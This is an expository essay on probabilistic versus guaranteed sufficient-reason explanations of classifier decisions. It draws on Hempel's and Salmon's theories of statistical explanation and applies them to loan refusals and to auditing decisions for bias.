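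An input in which feature 1 and exactly 250 light features are 1 is in class 1, and we can explain this by feature 1. If we change one of the 250 to 0, the new input is in class 0, and we can explain this by 544 of the 749 zeros that were already there. Both explanations meet their thresholds. Yet each explanation fits both inputs, since both have feature 1 at 1 and contain those 544 zeros.

At high confidence, at least one of two conflicting explanations has to be long. Suppose two δ-sufficient reasons for opposite classes agree on every feature they both fix. Let a be the number of features that only the first fixes, and b the number that only the second fixes.

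1. Let N be the number of inputs that fit both. The first reason has 2^b N completions and the second has 2^a N.
2. Every input that fits both is an exception to one of them, so together they have at least N exceptions.
3. Under the uniform distribution, exceptions make up at most 1 − δ of each reason's completions. It follows that

$$2^a + 2^b \ge \frac{1}{1-\delta}.$$

One of the two reasons must fix at least 19 features at δ = 0.999999, and at least six at δ = 0.99. So a person who receives only explanations that fix fewer than 19 features at δ = 0.999999 will never see two that fit the same input and support opposite classes. They may still meet an input that fits an explanation but is classified the other way.

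### An explanation with no features

Suppose a model outputs class 1 unless features 1 to 7 are all 0. Then 127 of every 128 inputs, or 99.2%, are in class 1. The empty set is therefore the smallest 0.99-sufficient reason for each of those decisions. Someone who asks why their input is in class 1 gets an explanation that names no features.

If the model checks six features instead of seven, the share drops to 63/64, or 98.4%. The smallest 0.99-sufficient reason is then any one of the six features that is 1, and it guarantees the class. The two models work the same way, and the features matter about as much in both. Only one of the two decisions gets an explanation, and only because the 0.99 threshold falls between 98.4% and 99.2%.

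So a high probability given some features doesn't show that those features matter. In the 1,000-feature model, feature 1 matters because fixing it raises the probability of class 1 from about 1/2 to almost 1, while fixing the empty set changes nothing by definition.

### Hempel's two kinds of explanation

Philosophers of science had this argument decades earlier about explanations of events. *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962) distinguished two basic modes of explanation, deductive and inductive.

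A deductive-nomological explanation derives an event from general laws and particular facts. A sufficient reason fits this pattern. The law is that every input with certain values gets class 1, the particular fact is that x has those values, and it follows that x gets class 1.

An inductive-statistical explanation replaces the strict law with a probability. *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation* (Hempel, 1968) gives the simplest kind two premises, that an F is a G with probability r and that i is an F. Together they support, with strength r, the conclusion that i is a G. Hempel requires r to be close to 1 but sets no common lower limit. A δ-sufficient reason has this form, with F standing for the fixed values and G for the class, and the user still has to choose δ.

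Hempel also found the conflict described above. In the example, Jones has been infected with the malaria parasite, and infected people contract malaria with probability 0.9. But Jones also carries one copy of the sickle-cell gene, and such carriers avoid malaria with probability 0.95. Both arguments have true premises, but their conclusions are opposite. Deductive explanations can't conflict like this, for the same reason that guaranteed explanations are coherent.

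Hempel objects that if Jones had fallen ill, our knowledge would have explained that equally well. Requiring that the event actually happened would rule out explaining malaria in a person who stayed healthy, but it wouldn't answer this objection. The same objection applies to the two neighboring inputs in the 1,000-feature model.

Hempel's solution is the requirement of maximal specificity. An explanation passes only if the outcome has the same probability in every narrower group we know the individual belongs to, apart from differences that follow from probability theory alone. For someone who knows that Jones is infected and has the gene, the relevant group is people with both, who avoid malaria with probability 0.95. So the infection alone can't explain an illness, but the gene can explain Jones's good health.

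Applied to the 1,000-feature model, the requirement gives different verdicts for different people:

- For someone who knows only that feature 1 is 1, feature 1 can explain class 1.
- For someone who also knows about the 544 zeros, it can't, because the two facts together give class 0 with probability 0.98.
- For someone who knows all 1,000 values and can run the model, no explanation with exceptions passes. The narrowest group contains only the instance itself, and there the probability of its class is exactly 1.

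A sufficient reason passes for all of them, since no further information about the input can change a probability of 1.

The match with Hempel is imperfect here. The model is deterministic, so the complete input determines the decision. The probability comes entirely from the values that the explanation leaves out, which the bank or the applicant usually has on file. A doctor may have to settle for a statistical explanation because nobody knows the strict law, whereas a classifier's decision always has a deductive explanation, and people choose the statistical one because it is shorter.

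### Salmon's reply

Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, argued that high probability is the wrong test. One counterexample is a man who takes vitamin C and recovers from a cold within a week. Almost all colds clear up within a week after a dose of vitamin C, so the argument fits Hempel's pattern, but colds clear up just as often without it. Deductive explanations have the same problem. Every man who takes his wife's birth control pills avoids pregnancy, but the pills have nothing to do with it.

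Requiring minimality solves part of this problem by removing irrelevant features. Suppose a classifier predicts pregnancy and always outputs "no" for men. "Male and takes the pill" guarantees that output, but it isn't subset-minimal, because "male" alone is enough. In the vitamin C case, minimality removes the vitamin, but if nearly all colds clear up within a week, the smallest high-confidence explanation of a recovery contains no features at all.

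For Salmon, an answer to "Why is this A also a B?" has to name a further property C that changes the probability of B among the A's. The empty set names no property, so it can't be an answer, but feature 1 can be one if the question is why an input is in class 1.

In Salmon's account, the aim is to place the case in a homogeneous group. A group is homogeneous if no further property, apart from the outcome itself, can divide it into parts where the outcome has different probabilities. Salmon gives the example of radioactive atoms, since nothing distinguishes in advance the atoms that will decay from those that won't. For a deterministic classifier, a group defined by fixed feature values is homogeneous only if all its members are in the same class. Salmon's rule is to choose the broadest homogeneous group. Among explanations that list feature values, that means a minimum sufficient reason,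 which has 251 features in the 1,000-feature model. Taken literally, the rule therefore selects an explanation that always holds over a smaller one that almost always holds.

However, Salmon also measures how far a group is from being homogeneous, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a deterministic classifier in which a share p of the group is in class 1, the measure is

$$4p(1-p).$$

| Model | Features fixed | Probability of class 1 | Inhomogeneity |
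|---|---|---|---|
| One heavy feature | none | about 1/2 | about 1 |
| One heavy feature | feature 1 | 1 − 3 × 10^−59 | about 10^−58 |
| One heavy feature | feature 1 and 250 light features | 1 | 0 |
| Class 1 unless seven features are all 0 | none | 127/128 | 0.03 |
| Class 1 unless seven features are all 0 | one of the seven, at 1 | 1 | 0 |

Feature 1 removes almost all the inhomogeneity, and the other 250 features remove the last 10^−58. The empty set removes none. By this measure, feature 1 is a good explanation and the empty set is no explanation, although both are 0.99-sufficient reasons.

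Salmon's view also allows explanations that give the decision a probability below any reasonable δ. If a fact about an applicant raises the probability of refusal from 1% to 40%, it is relevant to a refusal but isn't a 0.95-sufficient reason for it.

Relevance can mislead when features depend on each other. A falling barometer raises the probability of a storm but doesn't cause it. Salmon excludes the barometer from the explanation because the drop in atmospheric pressure "screens off" the reading. Once we know the pressure, the reading makes no difference to the probability of a storm, but the pressure still matters once we know the reading. A δ-sufficient reason under a realistic distribution needs a similar rule, because it may contain a feature that the classifier ignores. Once we fix the features that the classifier uses, the ignored one makes no difference to the decision.

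### Where researchers disagree

Wang and colleagues hold that the two kinds of explanation differ in degree. They describe logical explanations as the extreme case, in which certainty takes complete priority over simplicity, and anchors as an empirical approximation of the same probability. Wäldchen and colleagues take a similar view and consider the guarantee of certainty too strict for images.

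Darwiche and Hirth start from sufficient reasons, which guarantee the decision, and treat anchors as approximations of them. They cite work that calls an approximation "optimistic" if it is only a part of a sufficient reason. By that definition, feature 1 alone is an optimistic approximation because it omits the other 250 features of the sufficient reason.

Marques-Silva insists on rigor, especially where a wrong decision is dangerous, and warns that explanations without it can foster distrust. But in the same survey, Marques-Silva acknowledges that guaranteed explanations can be far larger than a person can understand, and presents probabilistic explanations as a way to shorten them with strong theoretical guarantees. Marques-Silva instead criticizes methods such as LIME and anchors, which treat the model as a black box and can return unsound results. So for Marques-Silva, an explanation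 with exceptions can still be rigorous if someone can prove how rare they are.

### A refused loan

Subercaseaux and colleagues imagine a bank customer who wants a 0.95-sufficient reason for being refused a loan, meaning a short profile where the bank would also refuse 95% of the other applicants who fit it. They suggest that the customer would hardly care if the true figure were 94.9997%, but would care if the explanation were longer. The bank has to be stricter about the figure, because overstating the probability would be misleading and could cause legal trouble.

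Their algorithm can serve both the customer and the bank. With δ = 0.95 and a total tolerance of 0.02, the customer's version looks for the smallest explanation at some threshold between 0.93 and 0.95, which is never longer than the smallest one at 0.95. The bank's version uses a threshold between 0.95 and 0.97, so the explanation may be longer but still meets the promised 0.95.

But the applicant may also want to know what to do next. Suppose the bank gives 10 points for missed payments and 1 point for each of 12 minor warning signs, and refuses anyone with 13 points or more. An applicant with missed payments and five minor signs has 15 points.

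| Kind of explanation | For this applicant |
|---|---|
| 0.95-sufficient reason | missed payments |
| Sufficient reason | missed payments and three particular minor signs |
| Complete reason | missed payments and at least three of the five minor signs |
| Contrastive explanation | the missed payments, or any three of the five minor signs |

The first row holds with probability 0.98 if each minor sign is present half the time. It is the best short answer to what led to the refusal. But the applicant could conclude from it that nothing else matters, even though clearing any three of the minor signs would be enough for approval. The sufficient reason can mislead too, since clearing one of its three signs would leave 14 points.

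The contrastive explanation in the last row answers the practical question. It is a minimal set of features whose change would alter the decision while everything else stays the same. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) notes that counterfactual explanations like this are usually more compact than deductive ones, because they can omit the unchanged factors. This applicant probably can't erase the missed payments, so the useful part is the choice among the minor signs.

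The bank has to be able to defend its explanation when customers compare their decisions. An applicant with missed payments and only two minor signs has 12 points and gets the loan. If the bank told the refused applicant that the reason was missed payments, that applicant can point to someone who also missed payments but got the loan. The bank can avoid this by stating the 2% of exceptions along with the reason, or by giving a sufficient reason, which has no exceptions.

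An auditor looking for discrimination needs more than either of them. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as sex, could reverse it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. In their example, a college admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three other conditions: they passed an exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, and is a man from a rich hometown. One sufficient reason for admitting him is that he has good grades and is male, and the other is that he has good grades and comes from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are both protected features, so his admission is biased.

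A δ-sufficient reason can hide this. Good grades alone lead to admission in seven of eight completions, so they are a 7/8-sufficient reason for admitting Bob, and that reason includes no protected feature. Raising δ doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one of the light features in the 1,000-feature model is protected, and in some input feature 1 and exactly 250 light features, including the protected one, equal 1. Changing the protected feature reverses the decision, yet feature 1 alone is a 0.999999-sufficient reason.

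However, if a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason contains a protected feature, and the features are independent, then the model uses that feature. Otherwise, dropping the feature would leave the probability unchanged, and the reason would not be minimal. High-confidence explanations can therefore prove that a model is biased, but they can't prove that a decision was unbiased.

To rule out bias in a decision, the auditor needs the complete reason, or some other check that covers every change to the protected features. Darwiche and Hirth compute the complete reason in linear time once they have the classifier as a suitable logical circuit. The check is even simpler for a linear model, where a decision for class 1 is biased exactly when the positive scores of the protected features add up to more than the margin.
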